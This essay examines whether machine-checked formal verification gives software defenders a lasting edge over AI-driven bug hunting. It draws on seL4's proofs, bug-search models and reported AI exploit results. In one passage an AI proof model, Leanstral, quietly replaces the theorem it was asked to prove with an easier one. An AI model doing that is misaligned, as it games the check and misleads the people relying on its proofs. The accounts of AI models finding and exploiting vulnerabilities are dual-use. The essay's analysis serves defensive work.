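# Does completed formal verification give software's defenders a lasting advantage over AI attackers?

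## What the argument claims and what a proof establishes

Formal verification means proving mathematically, with a machine checking the proof, that a program meets a written specification on every input the formal model allows. The method is decades old, but specialists had to write the proofs by hand, and for most software this cost more than anyone would pay. AI models have since become good at both finding security flaws in existing code and writing proofs.

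Together these changes have revived an argument about whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. An attacker normally needs only one flaw, while a defender has to find and repair all of them, and cheap AI search makes that imbalance worse. But once a defender has proven that a software component meets its specification, an attacker will find no bug of the kinds the proof excludes, no matter how long they search or how much AI they use. The defender has to produce the proof only once. If this is right, the advantage lasts no matter how good attackers' models become.

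How far the argument reaches depends on what exactly a proof establishes, and a very small program is enough to show it.

### A service that adds two numbers

In *Subversion-Resistance for Free from Formal Verification* (2026), Adam Chlipala, an MIT computer scientist who builds verified software, gives the example of an internet service that receives two positive whole numbers and returns their sum. A specification is a precise statement of what the service must do or never do. Chlipala's strong specification requires the reply to every request for *a* and *b* to be *a* + *b*, while his weak one requires only that every reply be a positive number.

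The implementation is the code that runs. Suppose it stores all numbers in a 32-bit format whose largest value is 2,147,483,647. On a typical processor, adding 1 to that value gives −2,147,483,648, which breaks both specifications.

A tester looks for such faults by running the program on sample inputs. There are about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ possible pairs, and testing them all at a billion a second would take about 146 years, so the tester has to choose. Everyday amounts all give correct sums. Very large numbers expose the fault at once, since about half of all pairs overflow. But a fault triggered by only one pair would survive almost any choice of samples, and an attacker could find it by reading the code. The problem is far worse in real systems. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod (2026) point out in *Escaping the Quicksand* that testing reaches only a tiny fraction of such systems' execution paths and internal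 states. That is enough testing to make software people will buy, but not enough to make it withstand attack.

A proof covers all the pairs at once. Trying to prove the strong specification of the 32-bit program reveals the bug. The proof fails because the machine's result equals *a* + *b* only if *a* + *b* is at most 2,147,483,647, and nothing guarantees that. Suppose the programmer fixes this by widening both numbers to 64 bits before adding them. Each input is at most 2³¹ − 1, so the sum is at most 2³² − 2, far below the 64-bit maximum of 2⁶³ − 1. These inequalities hold for every pair, so no sum can wrap round and the machine's result is always *a* + *b*. The weak specification follows, because two numbers of at least 1 add up to at least 2.

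Programs that loop, or that process lists of any length, have no largest case, so proofs about them usually rely on induction. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, illustrates induction in *A shallow dive into formal verification* (2026) by proving that every third Fibonacci number is even. The sequence begins 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, and each number after the first two is the sum of the two before it. The first three numbers are odd, odd, even. If any block of three has that pattern, the next block begins with odd + even, which is odd, continues with even + odd, which is odd, and ends with odd + odd, which is even. These two steps prove that the pattern holds for all of the infinitely many blocks.

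All of this reasoning is about a model, a mathematical description of the programming language and the machine. The proof for the adding service used one fact from its model, that 64-bit addition is exact as long as the result fits. If a careless model had treated machine integers as unlimited, one could have validly proved the faulty 32-bit program correct, though the theorem would not hold on the real processor. Good models are scarce. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod write that proving low-level code in the Rust language correct down to the binary requires validated descriptions of the processor architecture, the compiler's intermediate language, linking and loading, and Rust itself. They think a big step towards such foundations would take hundreds of millions of dollars in funding.

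The last component is the proof checker, the small program that accepts or rejects a finished proof. Systems such as Lean and Rocq let an author write a proof as a text file, and the checker compares each step with a short list of logical rules. One checker can serve proofs about machine code, network protocols and access rules. Chlipala (2018), in *The Surprising Security Benefits of End-to-End Formal Proofs*, considers this a large gain because defenders have to trust one small tool instead of new code for every new security mechanism. The origin of a proof also doesn't matter, so a language model can produce it by any means, because a checker with no AI in it determines whether the proof holds.

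A proof checker cannot verify that the theorem is the one people wanted, so someone still has to read the statement. Buterin recounts that Leanstral, an AI model tuned for writing Lean, once replaced the statement he had asked it to prove with an easier one.

### The gap a proof closes and the gap it leaves

The 32-bit service failed because the program departed from its specification. A proof closes that gap completely, so far as the model is accurate.

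A program can also match its specification and still fail the people who rely on it, because the specification omits something they need. The specification gap is the difference between what the specification requires and what its users need to be true. This gap is very large for the weak specification of the adding service, which requires only that every number returned be positive. A program that answers 7 to every request meets it. So does a program that never answers, because the specification doesn't require liveness, the property that a system eventually responds. The strong specification is much better, but a service that meets it may still keep a copy of every customer's figures, or reply faster for some secret values than for others.

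Buterin argues that when people call a program "correct", they mean roughly that it behaves as its users think its developers intended, and that nobody can write out a human intention in full as a formula. He therefore groups proofs with type systems and test suites, as ways for developers to state their intention more than once, in different forms, and have a machine check that the statements agree. But statements that agree can still all be wrong. He notes that developers might one day prove ten versions of Ethereum's virtual machine (the program that executes its contracts) equivalent, and then find that all ten share a flaw that lets a thief empty other people's accounts. He considers that much less likely than such a flaw in one of the present, unproven versions, which seems a fair estimate of how much the method helps.

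### The argument in five premises

For a particular component and a particular kind of harm, the claim of a lasting advantage needs five things to be true.

1. The theorem is true and covers every input. The checker has made no mistake, the proof has no hidden holes, and the theorem applies to the code that people actually run.
2. The specification rules out the harm. If a customer would suffer from a leak, then the specification has to forbid the leak.
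3. The model matches the real machine, in every respect that an attacker could exploit.
4. The unproven parts offer no other way in. Around each proven component lie a compiler, boot code, drivers, libraries and hardware, and an intruder is free to start with any of them.
5. The proof costs less than the losses it prevents and stays valid. Programs change, and so do specifications and proof tools. Proof maintenance is the work of repairing a proof afterwards.

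If premises 1 to 3 hold, the harm is impossible within the component. The excluded class consists of the kinds of bug that cannot occur there if the proof and its assumptions hold. Premise 4 extends this result to the surrounding system. Much of the risk under premises 3 and 4 lies in the trusted computing base, which is everything a proof assumes without proving it. The trusted computing base also includes the proof checker, which is relevant to premise 1.

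Premise 5 is economic, and AI has changed it the most. In *Prediction*, Martin Kleppmann (2025) observed that a human specialist still had to guide the AI that writes proofs, but he found it easy to imagine full automation within a few years. Cheaper proofs would make it affordable to attempt many more proofs, but they would not fix a bad specification or a bad model.

### Why a modest specification can exclude code injection

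Premise 2 looks hopeless at first, because attackers have many ways to make a program run their own code and regularly find new ones. They can overflow a memory buffer, slip database commands into a form field, plant scripts in a web page, or combine fragments of the program's legitimate code into a sequence that nobody wrote. If a specification had to forbid each technique by name, it would always omit those not yet invented.

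Chlipala's 2026 post replies with an argument that he says specialists have long known but too few others have heard. It applies to any proven component whose specification forbids at least one behaviour that an attacker could write as a program. If the component had an injection flaw, some input would make it run code of the attacker's choosing. The attacker could send that input with code for the forbidden behaviour, and the component would violate its specification. But the proof shows that no input can cause a violation, so the component has no such flaw.

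The reasoning does not depend on the details of buffers or databases, so it also applies to attack techniques that nobody has invented. It works even with very weak specifications. An attacker who controlled the adding service could make it return zero, which is neither the correct sum nor a positive number, so proving either specification would rule out such control. Chlipala had already made this point in 2018 with a program that finds the shortest route through a network. One might prove that it returns the shortest path, some path, or merely a list of points that exist in the network. A buffer overflow that gave an attacker control of the program would make all three claims false.

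The argument is sound, but its conclusion is narrower than it may appear. One condition, already covered by premise 3, concerns the model used in the proof. A buffer overflow happens at particular memory addresses. If the model has no addresses, it cannot represent overflows, so a proof about the model does not rule them out on a real machine. Chlipala therefore asks for end-to-end proofs that extend from the software down to the hardware.

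Another condition is that the attacker must be able to steer the program into behaviour that the specification both captures and forbids. An attacker who can run arbitrary code can do that, but many useful attacks give much less power. Thomas Dullien, a security researcher, builds his theory of exploits around this fact in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (2017). He treats software as a general-purpose computer's imitation of the machine its developers had in mind. A bug puts the computer into a "weird state" that corresponds to nothing in the intended machine. He defines an exploit as the use of such states to violate a stated security property, which need not involve running arbitrary code.

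Dullien's example is a tiny server that stores up to 5,000 pairs of passwords and secrets, each a 32-bit number, and releases a secret to whoever presents its password. The security property is that an attacker can do no better than guess, so after *n* messages to the server, the chance of having obtained a given secret is at most *n*/2³². Suppose a developer proves something weaker, for instance that every reply is either zero or a secret somebody stored earlier. By Chlipala's argument, this proof rules out takeover, since injected code could print some other number. But it still allows theft, because a bug that hands one user's secret to a stranger satisfies the weaker specification.

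Dullien then shows that a theorem can specify the attacker's powers. He lets his attacker flip one bit of memory, once, at any location the attacker chooses. He proves that a version of the server that stores its pairs in a flat array withstands this attack. A version that stores them in linked lists does not. An adversary model is the list of what an attacker can do and observe that a security proof assumes. The proof does not cover an attacker who has an ability missing from the list.

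Chlipala's argument fails when a system leaks secrets. He extends it to attackers who overwrite stored data by arguing that either the data was unimportant or the attacker can use it to push the system's behaviour outside the specification. But "unimportant" here has to mean unimportant to the specification. The adding service might hold a cryptographic key that never affects any sum. If the key affects how long a reply takes, an observer who times the replies may be able to recover it even though every sum is correct. A specification that covers only sums doesn't forbid this, however strong it is. Chlipala acknowledges the problem and gives timing leaks as an example of what people overlook when they write specifications. Researchers were also late to take it up. Conoly, Erbsen and Chlipala (2025) remark in *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs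 and Compilers* that verification has ruled out large classes of security-critical faults, while unintended leakage has received much less consideration.

### How strongly its advocates put the claim

Galois, which sells formal verification and so has a commercial interest in promoting it, makes the boldest version of the argument. Its *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* calls proving a system correct "the last patch you need". The surrounding text is more careful than that slogan. It refers to critical components and entire classes of vulnerabilities, and it concedes that current tools are fragmented and hard to deploy widely.

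Chlipala wrote in 2026 that formal verification may be the most potent protection against misbehaviour by superintelligent systems, provided that people can write specifications that block the bad behaviour. In 2018 he had warned that human error in auditing the few remaining trusted parts could still have serious consequences.

Buterin's essay of 18 May 2026 disputes the view that defenders must now spend more on AI than attackers do. He expects the surge in AI bug-finding to be a difficult transition, after which defenders will be better placed than before. But he gives formal verification only part of the credit. Memory-safe languages, sandboxing, better testing and audited libraries had been reducing vulnerabilities for decades, and he sees AI-assisted proof as accelerating that trend. He thinks it works best where the goal is much simpler to state than the program that achieves it, as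 in much of the cryptography that Ethereum needs. His strongest prediction, that bugs will prove not to be inevitable, covers only a small secure core of software. He expects the code around it to remain as buggy as ever. Buterin has a stake in this, since he wants Ethereum to be one of those cores.

### Defence-dominant, one class at a time

These writers hope to make software "defence-dominant", a term from the study of war. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis asked whether a state has to spend more or less than one dollar on defence to offset each dollar that a rival spends on forces for attack. If it can spend less, defence has the advantage and an arms race tends to die down, because each side can restore its security with a smaller increase in spending than the one it is responding to. Software is defence-dominant when added resources on both sides help the defender more than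 the attacker.

If premises 1 to 3 hold, an attacker gains nothing by spending more on searching for attacks in an excluded class, so within that class the ratio favours the defender as much as it could. Attackers will instead spend the money on an unproven library, the processor, or whatever the specification left out, where the ratio is the same as before the proof (how it shifts as both sides invest more is a separate question). A claim that verified software is defence-dominant is therefore incomplete unless it names the class of attack. The adding service, with its strong specification proven down to the hardware, is defence-dominant against wrong sums and code injection, but the proof gives it no advantage against timing attacks.

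## Repeated search for bugs in software without proofs

Most software has no formal proof. How much a proof helps defenders depends on how well they would do against attackers without one, as both sides search harder for bugs and AI makes searching easier.

### An attacker, a defender and a million bugs

Suppose a searcher has the same small chance of finding bug *i* in every hour of work, and call this rate *rᵢ*. If we divide *t* hours of searching into *n* short intervals, the chance of missing the bug in one interval is about 1 − *rᵢt*/*n*. The chance of missing it in all of them is then about (1 − *rᵢt*/*n*)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−*rᵢt*) as *n* grows. The searcher therefore finds the bug within *t* hours with probability 1 − exp(−*rᵢt*). While *rᵢt* is small, this probability is close to *rᵢt*, so doubling the hours roughly doubles the chance of finding the bug.

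Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, worked through an example of this kind in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). He imagined that Windows 2000 had a million bugs and that finding each one would take an average of a billion hours of testing. The attacker, Paddy, works for the Irish Republican Army and wants the British Army's list of informers. He has a day job, so he can test for only 1,000 hours a year. The defender, Brian, has the source code and the help of dozens of PhDs, and benefits from ten million hours of testing a year.

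Paddy's chance of finding any given bug in a year is one in a million, and there are a million bugs, so he finds about one. Brian's chance for any given bug is 1 − exp(−0.01), or about 1%, so he finds nearly 10,000. Anderson gives 100,000 bugs and 10% for Brian's first year, ten times what his own inputs imply. At ten million hours a year, Brian needs ten years to reach about 10%. The error makes Anderson's case look weaker than it is, because Brian does ten thousand times as much work as Paddy and still has a 99% chance of missing the bug Paddy found. To have a 95% chance of finding it, he would need three billion hours, or 300 years at his present rate.

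Paddy, the attacker, can use any bug he finds, but Brian, the defender, can stop him only by finding the same one. Anderson concluded that even a moderately funded attacker can break anything large and complex, as long as it has enough different vulnerabilities for the statistics to apply.

If an attacker searches for *a* hours and a defender for *d* hours, the expected number of bugs that only the attacker knows is

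Σ (1 − exp(−*rᵢa*)) × exp(−*rᵢd*),

with one term for each bug. Now suppose that a proof excludes a whole class of bug. The sum for that class has no terms, so it is zero whether the attacker searches for 1,000 hours or 1,000 million, and *a* drops out. It does not drop out for any other class. If proofs had excluded half of Anderson's million bugs, Paddy would find one every two years instead of every year, and he could make up the loss by recruiting one friend. Attacks through the excluded bugs would be impossible, but attacks in general would only be twice as expensive.

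Anderson looked for ways out of what he called a statistical trap. If only 1% of the bugs affected security, Paddy would just need 100 volunteers, or a grey market in which to swap bugs. A single change might remove a whole class of bugs, as a new compiler might do for stack overflows. Designers might also make the security-critical part so small that somebody could find all its bugs. Anderson expected commercial pressure to prevent this, since a minimal core makes applications harder to write and platform vendors want to please application developers. Formal verification depends on both removing whole classes of bugs and keeping the security-critical part small, and the same commercial pressure works against it.

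### When more searching favours the defender

Paddy and Brian have fixed budgets. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked what happens when both sides' budgets grow. They argue that Jervis's ratio of defensive to offensive spending can change with how much the two sides are already spending.

Their model counts zero-days, which are vulnerabilities that an attacker knows about and the software's developers do not. Let *N* be the number of vulnerabilities, and measure the attacker's effort *A* and the defender's effort *D* so that one unit finds one vulnerability on average. Then

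expected zero-days = min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*.

The expected number of zero-days is the number of vulnerabilities the attacker finds multiplied by the share of them that the defender has missed. With ten vulnerabilities and one unit of effort on each side, the attacker can expect 0.9 zero-days. With five units each, the attacker can expect 2.5, with eight 1.6, and with ten none. Both sides search at random, so at low effort they rarely find the same vulnerabilities, and extra effort on both sides helps the attacker. At high effort, the defender has found so many that the attacker finds few the defender has missed. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling.

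The first phase can be very long. If both sides search for equal times under the exponential rule, and *p* is the chance that each has found a given bug, the attacker alone knows of about *Np*(1 − *p*) bugs. This number peaks at *p* = ½. For Anderson's million bugs, the peak would come after each side had searched for about 693 million hours, when the attacker would know of 250,000 bugs unknown to the defender. The number would not fall below one until each side had searched for nearly 14 billion hours. A proof would spare the defender this period of exposure, but only for the class of bugs it excludes.

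Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula assumes that the two sides' discoveries are independent, that nobody adds new vulnerabilities, and that discoveries grow in proportion to effort until no vulnerabilities remain. They find that correlated discoveries would help the defender, who would be more likely to have already found whatever the attacker finds. They thought highly optimised tools might produce such a correlation. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence of this. It describes how researchers at the AI company Anthropic point each run of their model at a different file, partly to avoid finding the same bug hundreds of times. If Paddy and Brian used similar models, Brian's 1% would be far too pessimistic.

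Older evidence suggests less overlap between the bugs that attackers and defenders find. Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that attackers are unlikely to rediscover what defenders find, and a 2017 RAND study supported him, though Garfinkel and Dafoe do not consider it conclusive. They conclude that automation's short-term effect is ambiguous. In the long run, they expect it to favour defence decisively if defenders can find the large majority of vulnerabilities in their systems, and find them faster than developers add new ones.

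In the formula, a vulnerability also becomes harmless as soon as the defender discovers it. In practice, somebody has to write a patch and users have to install it, and defenders have struggled most with these steps in 2026.

### Are bugs few or practically endless?

If *N* is small, a determined defender can get past the peak by searching, and a proof only saves time. If *N* is practically infinite, the search never ends, and only a proof or a redesign can eliminate a class of bugs.

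In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, Breunig (2026) argued that the search for bugs is endless. His evidence was a test in which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had Claude Mythos Preview attempt a simulated 32-step takeover of a corporate network, which would take a human about 20 hours. Anthropic had given the model only to selected organisations because of its skill at attacking software. It completed the takeover in three of ten attempts. Each attempt cost $12,500 and had a budget of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text by which AI companies measure and charge for use. AISI saw no sign of diminishing returns from using more tokens within that budget.

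Breunig concluded that defenders have to spend more tokens on finding exploits than attackers will spend on using them. He compared this to proof of work, in which cryptocurrency miners compete through raw computation rather than cleverness. An attacker will spend up to the market value of an exploit, so that value determines how much the defender has to spend. He therefore expects shared open-source libraries to keep an advantage over code that each company writes for itself, because a library's many users can pool what they spend on securing it.

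His premise about spending has held up. Crosley reports in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* that by July 2026 AISI had counted four publicly released closed models that had finished the same simulation, the best two in six and seven of ten attempts. But the simulation measures progress through an attack its designers know is possible, not how many undiscovered bugs a real program contains, so it doesn't show whether a defender who kept spending would eventually run out of bugs to find.

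Salvatore Sanfilippo, a programmer who writes as antirez, disputes the comparison to proof of work. He argues that enough computation is guaranteed to solve a proof-of-work puzzle, but repeated runs of a model on the same code eventually exhaust the paths it can usefully explore. After that, the limit is the model's intelligence. His example is a 27-year-old bug that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The code that handles acknowledgements of network data did not check the start of an acknowledged range. This was harmless on its own, but combined with an integer overflow, it let one number count as both below and above the same region. The system then deleted the last remaining entry in a list, tried to extend the list anyway, and crashed. Sanfilippo reports that the weak models he tried sometimes identify the missing check or the overflow, but without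 working out that the two together cause a crash. This is one programmer's experiment, but it is easy to repeat.

In the search model, his point means that *rᵢ* can be zero for a weak AI model, which then won't find the bug however long it runs. A stronger AI model has different rates, so a defender who has run today's best one until it finds nothing new has learned much more about that AI model than about *N*. zkSecurity's *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap* draws a similar conclusion about human and AI audits of cryptographic code, calling a three-year-old audit almost worthless in most cases, even if nobody has changed the code since. zkSecurity sells audits, so it profits if customers agree, but it also admits that its own AI auditors missed bugs its staff later found.

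Saghir, in *The verification asymmetry*, objects to Breunig on logical grounds. An attacker claims that a vulnerability exists and can show this with one working exploit. A defender who wants to be safe has to claim that none exists, which no amount of testing can establish. A defender who outspends every attacker is only searching for vulnerabilities more often. Saghir overstates this by saying that nobody can check such universal claims, since a proof of the adding service checks one. He mentions formal proof as a way to establish them, but doubts that it will scale.

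Comparing independent searches would help determine *N*. If two teams each find 100 bugs in a program and 50 of those bugs were found by both, the program probably has about 200 (100 × 100 / 50). If only one was found by both, it probably has about 10,000. This method underestimates the total when some bugs are much easier to find than others, because both teams find the easy ones. Even so, the estimate would be better evidence than a rising count of discoveries, which is what most AI companies publish.

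### What Project Glasswing found and what maintainers repaired

The largest such count comes from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave about 50 partners access to Mythos Preview so that they could repair important software before attackers had comparable models. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update of 22 May, reports that after a month the partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Anthropic has also scanned open-source projects itself with Mythos Preview and other Claude models. The May counts for those scans are from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, and the November counts are from Anthropic's dashboard (2026).

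| Open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate vulnerabilities | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Between the two dates, maintainers received about 3,500 more reports and released about 530 more patches. Reports without a known patch roughly tripled, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. The true backlog is probably smaller, because some maintainers release patches without publishing an advisory and Anthropic may miss them. Some reports may also be false alarms, since Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 directly to maintainers without an outside check. Even a released patch protects only the users who install it.

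Nearly all these figures come from Anthropic, which sells the models and engaged the firms that review the candidates. The confirmation rate is high, but Help Net Security, drawing on an analysis by the software security company Echo, notes that the candidates reviewed in May were unlikely to be a random sample. They may have been the best ones. By November, outside firms had not reviewed 31,590 of the candidates, or 83%.

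Anthropic also counts as "confirmed" bugs that somebody had already reported, and real bugs that maintainers decline to fix because attackers can't normally reach the code. The security company VulnCheck lists duplication and reachability among the questions that maintainers still have to answer for each finding. Since the headline counts don't separate out the duplicates, they can't be used for the overlap estimate above either.

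The model's severity ratings have held up less well. Carlini and colleagues reported in April that human reviewers agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 cases. But Echo looked at 27 published vulnerabilities, eight of which Mythos Preview had rated critical, and found that independent scorers and maintainers agreed with only one of those eight ratings. In one case the model described an attacker taking control of other customers' workflows, but the maintainers rated the flaw low because the attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, finds something "fishy" in the data and objects that Anthropic asks for trust while withholding details. Anthropic says it withholds them until users have had time to patch, which is normal practice, but it means outsiders can't check most of the claims.

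The costs Anthropic reports for these searches are low. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old bug, or a few hundred dollars per finding. The run that found that bug cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, since nobody could have known which run would succeed. Several hundred runs on the video library FFmpeg cost about $10,000. Help Net Security puts the cost of a finding worth acting on at a few thousand dollars.

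Turning a known bug into a working attack is also cheap. Anthropic spent less than $2,000 and less than a day on an exploit that gives an ordinary Linux user full control of the machine. In a test on 50 known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, Mythos Preview produced working exploits in 181 of 250 trials, while an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced two. The test left out the browser's sandbox and other defences, and nobody outside Anthropic has replicated it.

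There is less evidence about how real attackers respond to such prices. The blockchain security firm PeckShield counted 16 cryptocurrency hacks in January 2026 and 50 in August, although August's losses of $136 million were about half of July's. zkSecurity, which cites these counts, thinks cheap AI has made small targets worth attacking. The counts are consistent with that explanation but do not show how many of the attackers used AI.

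### Does the backlog call for proofs or for faster patching?

The backlog seems to be an argument for faster patching. A serious bug found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average, and some open-source maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. Companies repairing their own code have done much better. In the first three weeks of a public test of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning tool for businesses, users patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic says the main reason for the difference is that open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and a slow disclosure process. More paid maintainers and better automated repair would help without requiring proofs.

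Starting on proofs would not shorten the present queue of repairs either. Trying to prove existing code correct also reveals bugs, as it did with the 32-bit adding service, and somebody has to repair them. The people who repair them might also have to write the specification.

The case for proofs is that patching removes only the bugs people have found. Even after every reported bug is fixed, a stronger model can search the same code again. If a proof rules out a class of bugs, that search would find no bugs of that class, provided the proof's assumptions hold. A maintainer who received a report of such a bug in a proven component would therefore know to look for a failed assumption.

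How much work this would save depends on the class of bug. Of the 95 or so vulnerabilities with public CVE numbers (the standard identifiers for known flaws) on Anthropic's dashboard, about two-thirds are memory errors, such as writing past the end of a buffer. If all bugs had that mix, excluding memory errors everywhere would triple the work an attacker needs to find each bug. The true share is probably lower, since Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors, partly because tools can confirm them automatically. The other vulnerabilities on the dashboard include one that allows forged certificates in the cryptographic library wolfSSL and one that lets an attacker become an administrator of the chat program Rocket.Chat without logging in. Proving memory safety would not exclude either of these, because that would take a specification that covers certificates or permissions.

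Memory-safe programming languages can prevent most memory errors without a separate proof, which weakens the case for proving memory safety alone. However, Mythos Preview found a memory error in a virtual machine monitor, the program that keeps cloud customers' systems apart, that was written in a memory-safe language. The error was in a section that has to handle raw memory directly, where the language's guarantees do not apply.

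The choice between patching and proof depends partly on how many bugs successive models find in software that has already been patched. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 after testing with Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Opus 4.6. The earlier search had clearly missed most of the bugs. But the second search used a stronger model and perhaps more effort, so the result doesn't show whether a third would find thousands more or almost none. If later searches soon found almost no bugs, fast patching might be enough for a project with Mozilla's resources. The case for proofs would be much stronger if each new model kept finding hundreds, at least for components where a proof costs less than the repeated searches and repairs it replaces.

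## seL4: an operating system kernel proven down to its machine code

The kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware. Every other program depends on it, so a single kernel bug can give an attacker control of the whole machine. In October 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model built working exploits for 948 separate flaws in the Linux kernel at about $1,279 each, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026).

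seL4 is a much smaller kernel with a machine-checked proof of functional correctness, the property that a program's behaviour always matches its specification. It is a microkernel. It keeps programs apart, passes messages between them and controls their access to memory and the processor, while device drivers run on top of it as ordinary programs. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, give its size as 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. Linux has more than 40 million lines.

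The team at the Australian research centre NICTA and the University of New South Wales wrote the proof in Isabelle, a system that lets an author type "sorry" in place of a missing proof and carry on. According to the seL4 project's history, the team removed the last "sorry" on 29 July 2009.

### Four descriptions of the same kernel

The proof connects four descriptions, each more detailed than the one before.

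- The abstract specification states what every call to the kernel does, without explaining how. It takes up 4,900 lines of Isabelle.
- The executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms, in 13,000 lines. The team generated it from a prototype in the programming language Haskell.
- The C code is a version that the team rewrote by hand for speed.
- The binary is the sequence of machine instructions that the processor runs.

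Neighbouring levels are linked by refinement. A lower-level description refines a higher one if the higher one allows all of the lower one's behaviours. For example, a specification might let the kernel run any waiting program next, while the code always picks the one that has waited longest. The code refines the specification because the specification allows every choice the code makes. If the code sometimes picked a program that had already finished, it would not refine the specification.

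A kernel can run for years, so the proof compares single steps rather than whole histories. It uses a relation *R* that pairs each state of the code with the abstract states that describe the same situation. The proof shows that if *s* and *σ* are related, and the code can move from *s* to *s′*, then the specification can move from *σ* to some *σ′* that is related to *s′*. If the code and the specification start in related states, the specification can therefore match every later step of the code, by the same kind of induction as in the Fibonacci example. The C code refines the executable specification, which refines the abstract one. Refinement is transitive, so the C code also refines the abstract specification.

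In some steps of the model, programs running on the kernel can make any change to any memory they can reach, so the theorem holds for malicious programs as well as buggy ones.

Most of the work went into proving more than 150 invariants, which are facts that hold before and after every kernel call. Some of them justify shortcuts in the code. For example, before the kernel reuses a block of memory, nothing may still point to it, or an attacker could corrupt whatever goes there next. Searching all of memory for stray pointers would be slow, so seL4 makes a quick check on its capabilities, the unforgeable tokens that give a program the right to use something. The kernel keeps them in a family tree and reuses a block only if the block's capability has no descendants.

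Three invariants show that this is enough. First, there is a capability somewhere for any object that refers to another object. Second, any capability for an object inside the block descends from the block's own capability. So if the block's capability has no descendants, the objects in the block refer to nothing. Third, if *x* refers to *y*, then *x* can be reached from *y*, so nothing can refer to the objects in the block either.

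Klein and colleagues concluded from the completed refinement proof that the kernel never crashes, follows a null pointer or enters an infinite loop, and that no program can subvert it with a buffer overflow or a malformed request. These conclusions depend on the proof's assumptions, which in 2009 included the assumption that the compiler had translated the C code correctly.

*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team removed that assumption. An automatic tool compares the compiled instructions with the C code, function by function, using a model of the ARM processor that other researchers had tested extensively against real chips. Because the tool checks the compiler's output for this kernel, the compiler doesn't have to be correct in general. Users have to trust the tool instead, along with two automatic provers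 that it calls.

The check succeeded for every function in the original proof when the team compiled the kernel at a modest optimisation level. At the higher level that users normally chose, it succeeded for 214 of 266 functions. Most of the others contained hardware instructions missing from the processor model, but 13 were failures of the tool. In 2014, therefore, most people ran a binary with a weaker proof. Choosing the binary with the strongest proof typically made system calls 15–25% slower.

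### Integrity and confidentiality

Functional correctness reduces questions about the kernel to questions about its specification, but the specification is 4,900 lines of logic, too long for a reader to see that it keeps an attacker out. The team therefore proved two security theorems about the specification.

Both start from a policy. The system's designer assigns each program and its memory to a component and lists each component's rights over the others, such as reading, writing or sending messages. The integrity theorem is that no component changes what it has no right to change. More precisely, the policy authorises every difference between the machine's state before and after any kernel call. A companion theorem establishes that no component can acquire rights beyond those in the policy, so integrity also holds for all later calls. This works only if the policy is sensible. For example,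 it must not let an untrusted component pass its rights to another.

Refinement preserves properties of this kind, so those the team proved for the short specification automatically held for the C code. The integrity proof took 7.4 person-months, compared with about 20 person-years for functional correctness.

The confidentiality theorem states that no component can obtain information it is not authorized to access. It was harder to prove, because reading leaves no trace and because a program can meet an ordinary specification and still leak secrets. Klein and colleagues illustrate the second problem with a small program. Let *v*₁ be a variable that component A can read, and let *v*₂ be a secret of component B. The specification requires only that *v*₁ become 0 or 1. The program sets *v*₁ to 0 if *v*₂ is non-zero and to 1 otherwise, so it meets the specification but reveals to A whether *v*₂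 is zero.

Every run of this program meets the specification, so a proof of functional correctness would succeed. But A can tell from *v*₁ whether B's secret is zero, because the specification permits either 0 or 1 as a result and the program uses the secret to choose between them. Detecting the leak requires comparing two runs with different secrets, since each run on its own gives a permitted result.

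The confidentiality theorem makes that comparison between two states of the system that agree on everything A may learn about but differ elsewhere. After one step, A's view must be the same in both. The small program fails this test because, with *v*₂ = 0 in one state and *v*₂ = 1 in the other, A sees different values of *v*₁.

To prove the theorem for seL4, the team had to remove from the specification every open choice that a component could observe. They also had to replace the kernel's original scheduler, which might let one component's activity affect when another ran, with a fixed rotation between components. The whole effort took 40.7 person-months, about half of it spent on the new scheduler, removing the choices and repairing earlier proofs. The kernel was already functionally correct but needed new code before it could keep information secret, which is good evidence that premise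 2 is a separate requirement.

The confidentiality proof also requires the system to switch off all interrupts except the timer's, so device drivers have to keep checking whether their devices need attention. The proof covers only the channels in its model, which doesn't represent time, so it doesn't rule out leaks through timing.

### What the proofs assume

The project publishes its assumptions in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. These are the main ones.

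- The hardware works as the model predicts.
- About 340 lines of assembly code on ARM, which handle entry to and exit from the kernel and direct access to the hardware, are correct. So is the management of caches and of the processor's stored address translations.
- About 1,200 lines of boot code leave the kernel in a correct starting state.
- No device overwrites the kernel. Many devices can write to memory directly, without going through the processor, so the drivers that control them need proofs of their own.
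- For the security theorems, somebody has configured the system to match the policy.

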